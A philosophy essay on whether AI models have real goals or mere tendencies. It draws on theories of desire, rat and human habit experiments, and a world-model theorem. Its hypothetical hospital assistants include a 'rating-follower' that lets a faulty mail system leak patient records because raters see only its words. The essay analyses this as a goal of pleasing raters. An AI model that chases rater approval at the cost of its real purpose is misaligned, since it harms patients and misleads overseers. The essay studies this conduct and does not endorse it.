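Ruth Millikan and David Papineau offer a better answer. On their kind of theory, a desire for *p* is a state whose function is to produce actions that bring *p* about. A state of mind can also have effects that are not its function, just as a heart makes a thumping noise although its function is to pump blood. The player's belief about his serve causes double faults, but that is not its function. Its function is presumably to keep track of what his serves tend to do, which would normally help him avoid the bad ones.

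However, a thing can have a function without wanting anything. The hospital gave the phrase-matcher its list of phrases in order to protect records, so protecting records is in some sense the list's job, but the phrase-matcher no more wants this than a lock does. An account of desire therefore needs belief-guided action as well as function. A desire does its job by leading the agent to do what the agent believes will work.

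Functions also depend on history, usually a history of natural selection or design. Suppose a perfect copy of a conscientious records clerk came together by chance this morning. It would do everything the clerk does, but none of its states would have a function, so on this theory it would not want to protect the records, even while it was protecting them. A function theorist can therefore make sense of the full-profile question and answer that something could have the whole profile without the attitude. That seems a lot to accept in order to solve a problem about nervous tennis players.

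Some philosophers raise a different objection to every theory that defines desire by action. A clerk may protect a record because he judges that he ought to, and John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that such a judgement can move him without any prior desire. If so, the judgement would fit the belief-guided definition without being a desire, and moving him to act might be part of its function too. Defenders can deny that a belief about what is good could move anyone by itself, or they can add a condition that such beliefs don't meet, such as dispositions to pleasure. But the dispute makes little difference to the nurse's remark. A clerk who acts on such a judgement still approves of protecting records, and approval is a pro-attitude even if it isn't a desire.

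Timothy Schroeder (2004) defines desire by its role in learning rather than by action. Much as Putnam identified polio with the cause of its symptoms, Schroeder looks for the single thing in the brain that normally causes us to act, feel pleasure and pay attention in the ways we associate with wanting. He thinks this is the reward system, which releases dopamine and produces a kind of unconscious learning that makes an organism readier to repeat what has led to a reward. So to desire *p*, on his view, is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. He developed the idea from Fred Dretske, who argued in 1988 that an animal's desires determine which outcomes make it learn in this way. For example, a rat that wants sugar will learn to repeat what brings it sugar.

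Carolyn Morillo had already identified desire with activity in the reward system, but she took this activity to *be* pleasure. The two coincide, and stimulating the system with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure. Schroeder can answer that the system is only one of the normal causes of pleasure. Some drugs produce pleasure without acting on the system, and rats deprived of it still seem to enjoy tastes. These findings support Schroeder against Morillo, though they don't show that desire is a kind of learning.

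Schroeder's theory gives the right result for the tennis player, because a double fault doesn't reward him. It also explains how a tired parent can want a child's welfare as strongly as ever while doing less about it. On this theory, the strength of the desire depends on how much learning its apparent satisfaction would cause, and tiredness may affect only what the parent does.

Michael Bratman, Andrew Brook and Noa Latham have all objected, in different versions, that learning is too far from what we mean by wanting. On Schroeder's theory, a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel could still desire sunny days, so long as it represented them and learnt from them in the right way. It would not be pleased when the sun came out or do anything to bring about a sunny day. Schroeder's defenders can reply that ordinary ideas about a thing are often a poor guide to its nature, as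 with gold and polio. But a scientist who said that some gold had none of the features by which we recognise gold would need a very good theory to persuade us.

Schroeder's theory also classifies the assistants oddly. The rating-follower learns from raters' approval, so if it also represents that approval, it is a good candidate for desiring it. A privacy-guard that had stopped learning before the hospital installed it would desire nothing, however resourcefully it protected records. That looks like the wrong answer if the nurse is asking whether an assistant's refusals serve a goal. The belief-guided definition is closer to what she needs, and psychologists have found ways to test for something very similar.

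### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson asked when we are entitled to explain what an animal does by its beliefs and desires. They proposed that an action has to meet two criteria:

- The belief criterion: the animal performs the action because of a belief that the action brings about a certain outcome.
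- The desire criterion: the animal performs the action because it desires that outcome.

We can test each criterion with an experiment. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food, it should change its behaviour when pressing stops producing food or begins to prevent it. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less when the food becomes unattractive. A rat that goes on pressing regardless has a tendency to press, but we have no evidence that the tendency serves the goal of getting food.

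Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain why they want such strict tests in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, a later reply to critics. People find it natural to explain almost anything by beliefs and desires, even the way sunflowers turn towards light, so Heyes and Dickinson think that claims about what animals want will not be credible until somebody can say when to reject them. They add that an animal's normal surroundings are a bad place to look, because evolution has fitted behaviour to those surroundings and even a reflex will look sensible there. To find out whether the animal is pursuing a goal, we have to put it where the usual connection between the action and its result no longer holds.

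One way to test whether a tendency serves a goal is to reverse the connection between the behaviour and its outcome. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecks at a small lit shape because it has learnt that the shape signals food. The experimenters then withhold the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The shape stops being a signal for food, so the pecking dies out. Once the bird has stopped pecking, food follows the shape again and the pecking returns. The bird goes through two full cycles of this in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked because it believed that pecking brought food would have no reason to start again just when *not* pecking had begun to work.

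The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff raised a doubt about a similar experiment with chicks. The chicks kept running towards a food bowl, although approaching it made them less likely to reach the food. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks reached it often enough, perhaps 30% of the time, to keep believing that approaching the bowl was the way to get food. Heyes and Dickinson answer that occasional success cannot explain the cycle, because for the pigeons the food that revives the pecking comes on trials when the bird has not pecked. This seems a good answer for pigeons that show the cycle, but it doesn't rule out stubborn, mistaken beliefs in every animal that persists with a bad method.

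An animal may also fail a test because the experimenters changed the wrong thing. Suppose hungry rats have learnt to work for sugar water, and we then make them thirsty instead. Dickinson and a colleague found that the rats value the sugar water differently, and change how hard they work for it, only if they have previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats had been working from habit. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is conclusive, since a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other states. They defend their criteria as useful rather than logically watertight.

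### Rats that stop and rats that carry on

The best-known test of the desire criterion makes the outcome unpleasant and leaves the action alone. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two such experiments in 1981. Their method was as follows:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive a second kind of food, which arrives whether or not they press.
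2. The experimenters take away the opportunity to press and give the rats injections of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. For some rats the illness follows the food they had worked for, and for others it follows the free food. Each rat goes off the food that came before its illness.
3. The rats return to the lever, but pressing it now produces nothing.

The rats that had gone off the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats that had gone off the free food.

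All the rats had been ill and had gone off some food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain why one group pressed less. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't learn to press less by tasting the food again. No rat had ever pressed the lever and then felt sick from the result. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learnt separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. A person reasons the same way when she stops walking to a café after getting food poisoning from its cakes at a party.

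In 1982, Adams found that the result depends on how much practice the rats have had. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500. In each group, he made some rats ill after they ate the food. The others became ill at a different time and went on liking it. The rats were then free to press without reward, as before.

| Rewards earned in training | Rats that had gone off the food |
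|---|---|
| 100 | Pressed less than rats that still liked it |
| 500 | Pressed about as much as rats that still liked it |

The well-practised rats kept pressing for a food they would have refused to eat. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), the usual explanation is that long practice strengthens a direct link between the surroundings and the action. Eventually the sight of the lever is enough to make the rat press, whether or not it still wants the food. On this view, practice shifts control from a goal-directed system in the brain to a habit system. Studies of rats with brain damage support the distinction between the two systems.

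These experiments give the nurse's contrast a clear and respectable use. The test shows that only the less practised rats were still pressing because they wanted the food, while the well-practised rats had a tendency to press that no longer served that goal. Anyone who saw only the training would say that all the rats wanted the food and were pressing to get it, and might think the well-practised rats wanted it most.

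The contrast is about why the rat presses, not whether it wants anything. The well-practised rat still gets hungry and eats food it likes. Like the clerk who values privacy but turns a caller away because he dislikes the man's voice, the rat has a want that doesn't explain its act. A dispositionalist can accept all this, because pressing less when the food becomes disgusting is itself a disposition. On this account, the less practised rat has a richer set of dispositions than the well-practised one, and some of them are characteristic of wanting.

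Later work on rats has made the role of practice less certain. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules where food depends on the number of lever presses. The rats remained sensitive to the value of the food, and their goal-directed control seemed to grow with training. So it is risky to conclude that an action has become a mere habit just because the animal has often repeated it.

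### Why people are hard to turn into creatures of habit

For years, only one experiment had shown the same shift from goal to habit in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 volunteers to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain images on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. The volunteers then each ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to the keys. Those with one day's training pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those with three days' training kept pressing for it.

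de Wit and colleagues failed five times to show that extra practice has this effect, and two of the five attempts used Tricomi's own task. They calculated that 16 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Tricomi's, and to be safe they recruited at least 24 for each group. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learnt to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing the correct foot pedal in time. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that it was safe, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. Students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing it out of habit.

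Other methods have not worked much better. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the equivalent of the pigeon experiment, in which responding prevents the reward. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people's responses feel more automatic but did not make them less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. Perhaps it takes weeks or months of practice to produce a habit strong enough to measure. Or people may form habits but be able to override them when they have time to think. Several studies have found that people who choose sensibly when they have time fall back on old responses when they have to answer very quickly.

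Two teams that tried to repeat Tricomi's experiment, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found that extra training made no difference. But in each study, most participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to be sick of. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think it more likely that these participants were pursuing goals all along. The participants knew nobody would make them eat the snacks they earned. Some may have wanted to take the food home, or thought that earning more would count as doing well in the experiment. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, because they were embarrassed or wanted to leave.

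To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, then changed one of the two outcomes so that earning it meant losing money. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most students in both groups stopped responding for the bad outcome. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found that people who persisted tended to be those for whom the snack had kept more of its appeal.

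This explanation is more convincing than the idea that people acquire rigid habits in an afternoon, but the evidence for it has some weaknesses. The researchers had not planned the analyses of misunderstanding and of the older data in advance. They had also expected a single group of goal-directed participants, but their analysis divided the students into two. The threat of losing money may have made the students more careful, as well as making the outcome less attractive.

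Even so, the study shows how easily we can mistake an unknown goal for the absence of a goal. A woman who presses for crisps she doesn't want to eat today, because she means to give them to her son, looks just like someone pressing from habit. The experimenters have reduced the value of eating crisps now, but not the value of having them. Chisholm and Geach's point about the interdependence of attitudes applies here too. A devaluation test can show that an action doesn't serve a particular goal, but to conclude that it serves no goal, we would have to rule out the other goals it might serve.

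### Testing the three assistants

The hospital can test its assistants in a similar way, by changing what a refusal leads to and seeing which of them changes its replies. Suppose each assistant receives 100 messages from strangers who ask outright for a "patient record". In normal conditions, all three refuse every time. Each refusal keeps a record private and is also the reply that raters approve, so these results can't tell us what the refusals are for. The hospital then makes three changes, one at a time:

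- A fault in the mail system attaches the requested record to every refusal. A reply that refers the caller to the records office sends nothing. All three assistants receive a notice about the fault. The raters see only the text of each reply, so they approve of refusals as before.
- The mail system works properly again, but the hospital hires raters who prefer helpful answers. The assistants receive a file of these raters' verdicts on replies that other programs have given.
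- The old raters return. Mrs Okafor has published her whole record on her own website, and all 100 messages ask for it. The assistants receive a notice about this too.

During each test, nobody rates the assistants' own replies or tells them what those replies led to, just as the rats received no food. The table shows how many of the 100 messages each assistant refuses, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Phrase-matcher | Rating-follower | Privacy-guard |
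|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusing exposes the record | 100 | 99 | 3 |
| Raters prefer disclosure | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| The patient has published her record | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The phrase-matcher behaves like the well-practised rats. It refuses even when refusing sends the record to a stranger, when nobody approves, and when there is nothing left to protect. The nurse would be right to say that it has only a tendency to refuse, as the table shows.

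The privacy-guard meets both criteria. It stops refusing when refusals no longer protect the record, which is evidence that it had refused because it believed refusing would protect the record. It also stops when the patient has made privacy pointless, which is the closest equivalent here to making a rat's food disgusting.

Someone who tested the rating-follower only for privacy would put it in the same class as the phrase-matcher, because it would refuse almost every time, whether or not refusing did any good. But its replies change almost completely when the raters' preferences change, even before anyone has rated any of the new replies. By the standard we apply to the privacy-guard, the rating-follower's refusals serve the goal of getting approval. The nurse would be right to say that it doesn't care about privacy, but wrong to add that it only has a tendency to refuse.

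This verdict depends on how the rating-follower uses the file. A cruder program might ignore other programs' ratings and change only after raters had marked down its own refusals. It would also end up disclosing records, but it would keep refusing during the test, and we would have no more reason to credit it with a goal than to credit the well-practised rats with one. The desire criterion is also hard to apply directly to the rating-follower. A rat goes off a food that has made it ill, but nothing in the rating-follower's design seems able to make it go off approval. The same may be true of some human desires. A mother can't be given so much of her child's happiness that she tires of it, but nobody would conclude from this that she looks after the child out of habit.

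We can therefore use the test to find out which pro-attitude an assistant has, as well as whether it has one. Philosophers distinguish wanting something intrinsically, for its own sake, from wanting it instrumentally, as a means to something else. People often do both at once. A father may want his son to be well for the son's sake, and also because he would lose sleep if his son were not. The rating-follower doesn't want privacy in either way. It lets the faulty mail system keep sending out records because the raters see only its words. If the raters began to check whether records had leaked, it would have a reason to protect the records, and we could say it wanted privacy as a means to approval. That might satisfy a hospital that cared only about results, for as long as the raters kept checking.

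A look-up copy of the privacy-guard would produce the same numbers as the original, so someone who follows Block in denying that the copy wants anything can't appeal to these tests. We can use them only to tell whether a system has enough of the dispositions of wanting something, which is the partial-profile question. They also separate only the outcomes we have thought to separate. In every situation in the table, keeping records from people with no right to them also saves the hospital from complaints, so we can't yet tell which of these the privacy-guard is after. We could find out more by having a stranger ask for the file of a patient who died long ago and left no relatives. If the privacy-guard handed it over because nobody was left to complain, it was probably protecting the hospital all along.

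## Whether the goal must be represented inside the system

The look-up copy would pass all the hospital's tests, so someone who denies that it wants privacy has to identify something inside the privacy-guard that the copy lacks. An obvious candidate is a representation of the goal. Representationalists hold that to want or believe something is to have an inner state with the right content and to use it in the right way. On this view, a dispositional profile is evidence of an attitude, as a fever is evidence of an infection, but it is not the attitude itself, so the full-profile question makes sense to a representationalist.

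### The belief box and the desire box

Representationalists often explain their view with a picture that Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Jerry Fodor developed. In this picture, the mind contains two boxes, which hold sentences in an inner code. A clerk believes that the cabinet is locked if "The cabinet is locked" is in his belief box, and he wants it to be locked if that sentence is in his desire box. The boxes stand for ways the mind uses sentences, not for literal boxes in the brain. The clerk reasons from the sentences in his belief box and looks for ways to make the sentences in his desire box true.

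The representational view explains why people can want, fear, doubt or hope for the same things they can believe, since each attitude is a different relation to the same representation. It also explains why it matters how a person thinks of what he wants. Suppose a clerk wants to keep Mrs Okafor's record private but doesn't know that she is patient 417. He may hand over patient 417's file without hesitation, because he represents the same file in two ways and only one of these representations is in his desire box. A dispositionalist can say that he is disposed to protect the file under one name and not the other. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, the representationalists who have criticised Schwitzgebel most fully, would say that this is true but merely restates what we wanted to explain.

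Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that we literally store beliefs, much as a computer stores data. But we also seem to have beliefs that we never stored. In Dennett's example, most of us believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although the question had never occurred to us. The usual answer is that we quickly infer such beliefs from other things we have stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore predict that someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should agree to it faster than to "there are fewer than 127 planets", which takes an extra step. They admit that speed is only a rough guide to whether a belief is stored, because recalling an old password can take longer than making an easy inference.

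### Experiments that seem to require representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists explain much behaviour by representations, and that we should take beliefs to be whatever the best of these explanations require. One of their examples is a card-sorting task that Jerome Bruner and colleagues described in 1956. People are much faster and make fewer mistakes when they have to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack than when they have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two instructions cover the same cards, but someone following the negative instruction who turns up a spade has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. If believing that these are the cards to pick out were only a disposition to put certain cards in a pile, both groups would have the same belief, and the difference in speed would be unexplained.

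A dispositionalist can say that being disposed to sort quickly differs from being disposed to sort slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect this reply and ask where the two dispositions come from. That is a fair question, but Schwitzgebel does not deny that something inside people produces them. He denies only that this internal source is part of what it is to have a belief.

Another of their examples comes from Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's 1959 experiment. Volunteers did a dull and pointless task, such as repeatedly turning knobs a quarter of the way round. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task had been fun. Later, the volunteers paid $1 said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. This would be surprising if rewards simply made people fonder of whatever had earned them.

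The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie and $1 was not. A volunteer who thinks he is a decent person and remembers lying for a dollar feels uncomfortable. He relieves the discomfort by coming to believe that the task was fun after all, so that he was not really lying. Psychologists call this reducing dissonance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this explanation requires beliefs to be separate inner states that can conflict and cause one another to change. They cite similar findings about preferences. People who choose between two albums or household appliances they had ranked about equally tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower.

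Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment on unconscious inference. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a digit too briefly for them to notice. Flashing a 3 made participants respond faster to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. If the two digits had merely become associated, we might expect the effect to work in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies a rule of inference to representations because of their form.

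Schwitzgebel replies that a deep explanation is valuable only if we have good evidence for it. He thinks there is good evidence that the visual system represents motion, but not that everyone who believes there is beer in the fridge has an inner item with that content. He compares representationalists to someone who insists that extraverts must have a switch in their heads set to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain their behaviour.

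In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists have trouble specifying which representations cause an action, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. The representation that moved her might have been that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles of a certain brand in the fridge. He estimates that there are at least a billion such candidates, and finds it absurd to suppose that exactly 37 of them caused her to stand up. A representationalist might answer that Cynthia has a single detailed map of the kitchen. But a map can imply things its owner does not believe. If it contains a triangle, it implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which Cynthia may not believe if she knows no geometry.

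This is a good objection to a simple picture of the human brain, but it doesn't show that representationalism is incoherent. If engineers had written an assistant's goal on a single line of its program, we could identify the representation that caused its refusals.

None of the experiments compares two people who have the same dispositional profile but different representations, because people who sort cards at different speeds, or rate a task differently, differ in their dispositions. The experiments may show that representations produce the profile in human beings. To conclude that nothing could have an attitude without representations, we would also need to accept Putnam's idea that "wanting", like "polio", refers to the normal cause of its symptoms.

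### People who half believe

Schwitzgebel thinks his best cases are people who partly believe something. In one, a woman receives an email saying that a bridge will be closed, but the next morning she sets off towards it as usual and remembers the email only as she approaches. In another, a mother sincerely says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel sees no yes-or-no answer to whether the woman believed on the way that the bridge was closed, or whether the mother believes that her son doesn't smoke marijuana. But a sentence is presumably either in someone's belief box or not.

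Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the driver had stored the belief but failed to retrieve it, and that some representations are easier to retrieve than others. They also think that each of us stores beliefs in several separate places, so two beliefs can conflict for years without our noticing. David Lewis, for example, reported that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The mother similarly has two beliefs about her son, in different stores. In Schwitzgebel's version of the story, she also disapproves strongly of a friend whose child smokes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dissonance explains this. Thinking about teenagers and marijuana brings both beliefs to mind, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning her friend.

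Schwitzgebel sees no need to attribute contradictory beliefs to the mother. As with Alfred's gratitude, he thinks that once we know how she would act and react in various situations, there is nothing to add. He would accept that she has contradictory *representations* if scientists found evidence for them, but he would not call these beliefs.

In these cases, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum seem to have the better explanation, though Schwitzgebel's use of the word seems more natural. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that their theory will often conflict with ordinary judgements about what people believe. Mandelbaum thinks that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even while rejecting it as absurd, because the sentence is stored and begins to influence their thinking. A similar theory of desire might imply that the nurse wants things she has never shown any inclination to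 pursue, and few people would mean that by "want".

A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested using two terms, one for the pattern in a person's life and one for the stored state at work in the mind. In a 2022 post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel accepts that one person can have both. He says the remaining dispute is about which one makes her a believer, and that it may be minor as long as we discuss only ordinary people, in whom the two occur together. He also argues that representationalists face a dilemma. If they say that anything with the right dispositions thereby stores the right representation, they are really dispositionalists. If they make specific claims about how a mind must work, they risk being wrong, and the claims matter less to our reasons for ascribing beliefs. To escape the dilemma, they need an account of representation that requires more than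 the right dispositions but doesn't require a brain just like ours.

### What makes an inner state a representation

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss five conditions that philosophers have proposed. Suppose the privacy-guard has an inner signal that usually comes on when the caller is a stranger. The conditions would apply to the signal as follows:

- It should carry information. If 20% of all callers are strangers, but 95% of callers are strangers when the signal is on, the signal carries information about who is calling. Fred Dretske set a stricter standard, on which the signal must make it certain that the caller is a stranger, given suitable background conditions.
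- It should cause behaviour. If a technician turns the signal on by hand, the privacy-guard should begin to refuse. A warning light that nobody and nothing responds to would fail this condition.
- It should take part in reasoning of a familiar kind. For example, the privacy-guard might combine "this caller is a stranger" with "strangers may not see records" and conclude that this caller may not see them.
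- It should belong to a system whose structure matches what it represents, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The signals for a stranger and for a former employee might resemble each other more than either resembles the signal for a patient.
- Evolution, learning or something similar should have selected it for the information it carries. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, defends a theory of this kind.

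Information alone cannot explain mistakes. Paul Grice pointed out that if a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But a belief can be false, and the privacy-guard's signal may come on when Mrs Okafor herself rings on a bad line. If we consider only the information the signal carries, we could say that it has correctly detected "a stranger or a patient on a bad line". To call this a mistake, we have to say that the signal's job is to detect strangers. We may be able to infer this from its history, but the history may not settle exactly what the job is. A frog, for example, snaps at flies and at other small dark things that move, and philosophers have long disputed whether its brain state represents a fly, food or a small dark thing.

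The phrase-matcher has a representation too, since something in it registers that a message contains a listed phrase. This carries information about the message and causes the refusal, and a designer put it there to do so. The nurse can still object that nothing in the phrase-matcher represents *privacy*, since no state of the program depends on whether a record has been exposed. The rating-follower more plausibly represents its goal, as long as something in it tracks what raters approve.

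### From representing a goal to wanting it

A burglar may know what a householder wants and not want it himself. Similarly, the rating-follower might contain the sentence "The hospital wants records kept private" and use it to predict how raters will mark a reply. This representation could meet all five conditions and still be only a belief about what someone else wants. Changing "the hospital" to "I" wouldn't turn the belief into a desire, since people can be wrong about what they themselves want. For example, a student may be convinced by her parents that she wants to be a doctor when she doesn't.

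A desire therefore differs from a belief about what is wanted in how the system uses the representation, as well as in its content. To have the desire, the privacy-guard has to look for ways to keep records private, keep trying when they are exposed, and stop when there is nothing left to do. Smith and Pineda-Oliva mention the same tendencies in their dispositional accounts. Another reader of *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* commented that representationalists, like everyone else, have to explain how beliefs differ from desires, and that he could not see how they would do this without appealing to dispositions or functional role. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that a mind with beliefs and desires needs more than representations, and say that nearly every theory of these states combines representations with dispositions to act.

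Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would leave it to psychologists to discover how we use each kind of representation. They list generalisations about belief, for example that we acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when we meet evidence against them, and hold them more strongly the more we think about them. They don't offer a similar list for desire, though the experiments on devaluation and reward would be a natural place to start. But if their list defines belief, an assistant that calmly accepted contrary evidence might have no beliefs, however well it reasoned. It would be odd if being more reasonable than we are meant that it had no beliefs.

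It is also unclear how explicit the representation has to be. In an example of Dennett's, a programmer said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's moves, but the program contained no line about getting the queen out early. Similarly, two versions of the privacy-guard could always behave alike but work differently. One contains the instruction "Keep records private" and checks every plan against it. The other has no such instruction, but training has adjusted thousands of numbers that it uses to rank plans, so it ranks any plan that would expose a record near the bottom.

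A strict representationalist would say that only the version with the instruction wants privacy. A more liberal one could say that the adjusted numbers jointly represent the goal, because they make the ranking depend on whether a plan would expose a record, they guide what the assistant does, and training selected them for this. The clearest difference between the versions is that engineers could easily edit the written instruction. If they replaced "records" with "staff photographs", the assistant would protect photographs just as resourcefully. To make the same change in the other version, they might have to retrain it. But human desires are hard to edit too, and we still count them as desires. The liberal view seems better here, but it needs some limit on how widely a representation can be spread through a system. Otherwise, we would have to say that every system that behaves as if it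 had a goal represents that goal.

### What can we infer from competence?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can respond to its surroundings without storing a description of them. If he was right, a system might pursue goals well while representing very little. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that we can work out from its choices what its actions would probably lead to.

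The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. At least two actions are available.
- The agent can observe the state of the environment fully. What it does depends only on what has happened so far and on the goal that someone has given it.
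- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain new state, and let *P̂* be the estimate of *P* that we recover from the agent's choices. If *n* is greater than 1, then

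|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimate must become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. Suppose a hospital robot presses a pad beside a ward door, and the door opens 70% of the time. If δ is 0.2, the estimate can be wrong by at most about 0.07 when *n* is 101, and by at most about 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the bound for *n* = 101 would be about 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent robot might not need to distinguish this door from one that never opens.

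We recover the model by offering the agent bets. We tell the robot to press the pad ten times, returning to the door each time, and to bring about one of two results: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one, and we can tell which from its actions. We then ask again with a different *r*. The table shows the chance of each result if the door opens 70% of the time.

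| *r* | At most *r* openings | More than *r* openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible robot goes for "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 and for "at most *r*" when *r* is 7. Someone who had never seen the door could infer from this change that it opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, so its choices give a wider range.

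Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's last assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle longer goals. The theorem does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that a version of it holds there.

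No such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent always chooses the action most likely to produce a desired outcome at the next step, we may learn nothing from its choices about how probable that outcome is. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. So an assistant that only has to give the right reply to one message at a time may need no model of what its replies lead to.

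We learn more from the theorem than from Savage's method of deriving probabilities and utilities from consistent preferences. Richens and colleagues point out that we might be able to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acted purely at random, but this wouldn't show that it had learnt anything. Their method recovers the real probabilities, and an agent can't keep getting these right for many different goals without having information about them.

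But the theorem concerns only which action the agent would choose, given its history and goal. It applies however the agent works inside, so two agents with the same dispositions contain the same model in this sense, even if one of them is a look-up table. A representationalist who thinks that such a table has no beliefs therefore can't use the theorem to show what the table lacks. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

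The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own, because someone else supplies the goal each time. A taxi driver who can get to any address must know the streets well, but that doesn't tell us where he would go on his day off. Richens and colleagues compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. They note that researchers can fully determine the goal only if they know how the agent would behave in several different environments. The hospital had to do something similar when it let the mail system leak records and replaced the raters. Even with complete results from such tests, the hospital would know what the privacy-guard pursues but not whether a separate state inside it represents that goal.

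## Whether the agent must feel, value or have reasons

Suppose engineers open the privacy-guard and find its goal written on a single line, which it uses as a representationalist requires. The nurse may still say that the guard doesn't really value privacy, because it sees nothing good in keeping records private and wouldn't mind if they leaked. Some philosophers think an agent could lack all of this and still pursue a goal as flexibly as anyone else, and their standard example is a man who turns on radios.

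### Radio Man

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Philosophers call this character Radio Man. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that Radio Man acts intentionally and not by reflex. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them with explosives. So Radio Man, unlike the woman who stutters, fits the belief-guided definition of desire.

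Quinn thinks the state that disposes Radio Man to turn on radios gives him no reason to do so, not even a weak one that better reasons could outweigh. It may help to causally explain why he turns on a particular radio, but it "does not make the act sensible". Quinn concludes that a pro-attitude can't justify any action if it is just a state whose main function is to dispose someone to act. For an action to be justified, the person must also think that it leads to something good or away from something bad. This is a problem for anyone who holds both that desires give us reasons and that desires are just states that tend to produce action. Quinn says he isn't sure whether Radio Man has a desire, and that his argument doesn't depend on it.

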